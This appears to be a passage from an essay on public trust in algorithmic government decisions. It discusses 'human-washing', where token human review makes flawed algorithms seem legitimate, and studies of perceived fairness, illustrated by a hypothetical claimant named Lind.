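The 2026 experiments also tested the arrangement courts are most likely to adopt, in which a human sees an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. The 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made this way, by a human alone, or by an algorithm alone. Overall, the fairness gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if that person barely examined the case. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

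An official who signs forty refusals in an afternoon may win as much public confidence as one who reads every file. If so, courts that require human review would gain public approval whether or not officials actually reviewed the cases. That makes it harder to argue that the official who signs holds the authority.

Waldman and Martin found that government decisions made by a computer program seem more legitimate when people are involved, even if the decisions are likely to contain significant errors. Each respondent rated thirty short descriptions of decisions, from repairing potholes to granting parole, made by either a group of people or a program. The descriptions varied in their error rates and safeguards. Human involvement helped most in weighty matters such as parole, policing and healthcare. Respondents also marked down human decision-makers more than programs for the same mistakes,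 perhaps because people tend to trust technology. An agency could therefore lose less approval by blaming a wrong refusal on its software than by admitting that an official had made it.

Unlike those respondents, Lind would not know the error rate. An agency could improve her opinion of its refusal by adding a signature, offering a friendly chat that could not change the result, or giving well-written reasons that had played no part in the decision. In 2022, Chen and colleagues raised the possibility of long hearings that do not affect the outcome and soothing but untrue explanations. LLMs have since made both easy to produce.

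A better survey would ask claimants whether a refusal was fair, tell them how the agency had decided, and ask again. Lind would learn that the official had spent forty seconds on her file and that nobody had considered whether a library volunteer's advice could count. If many claimants changed their answers, the agency would know that their acceptance had depended on not knowing how it decided.
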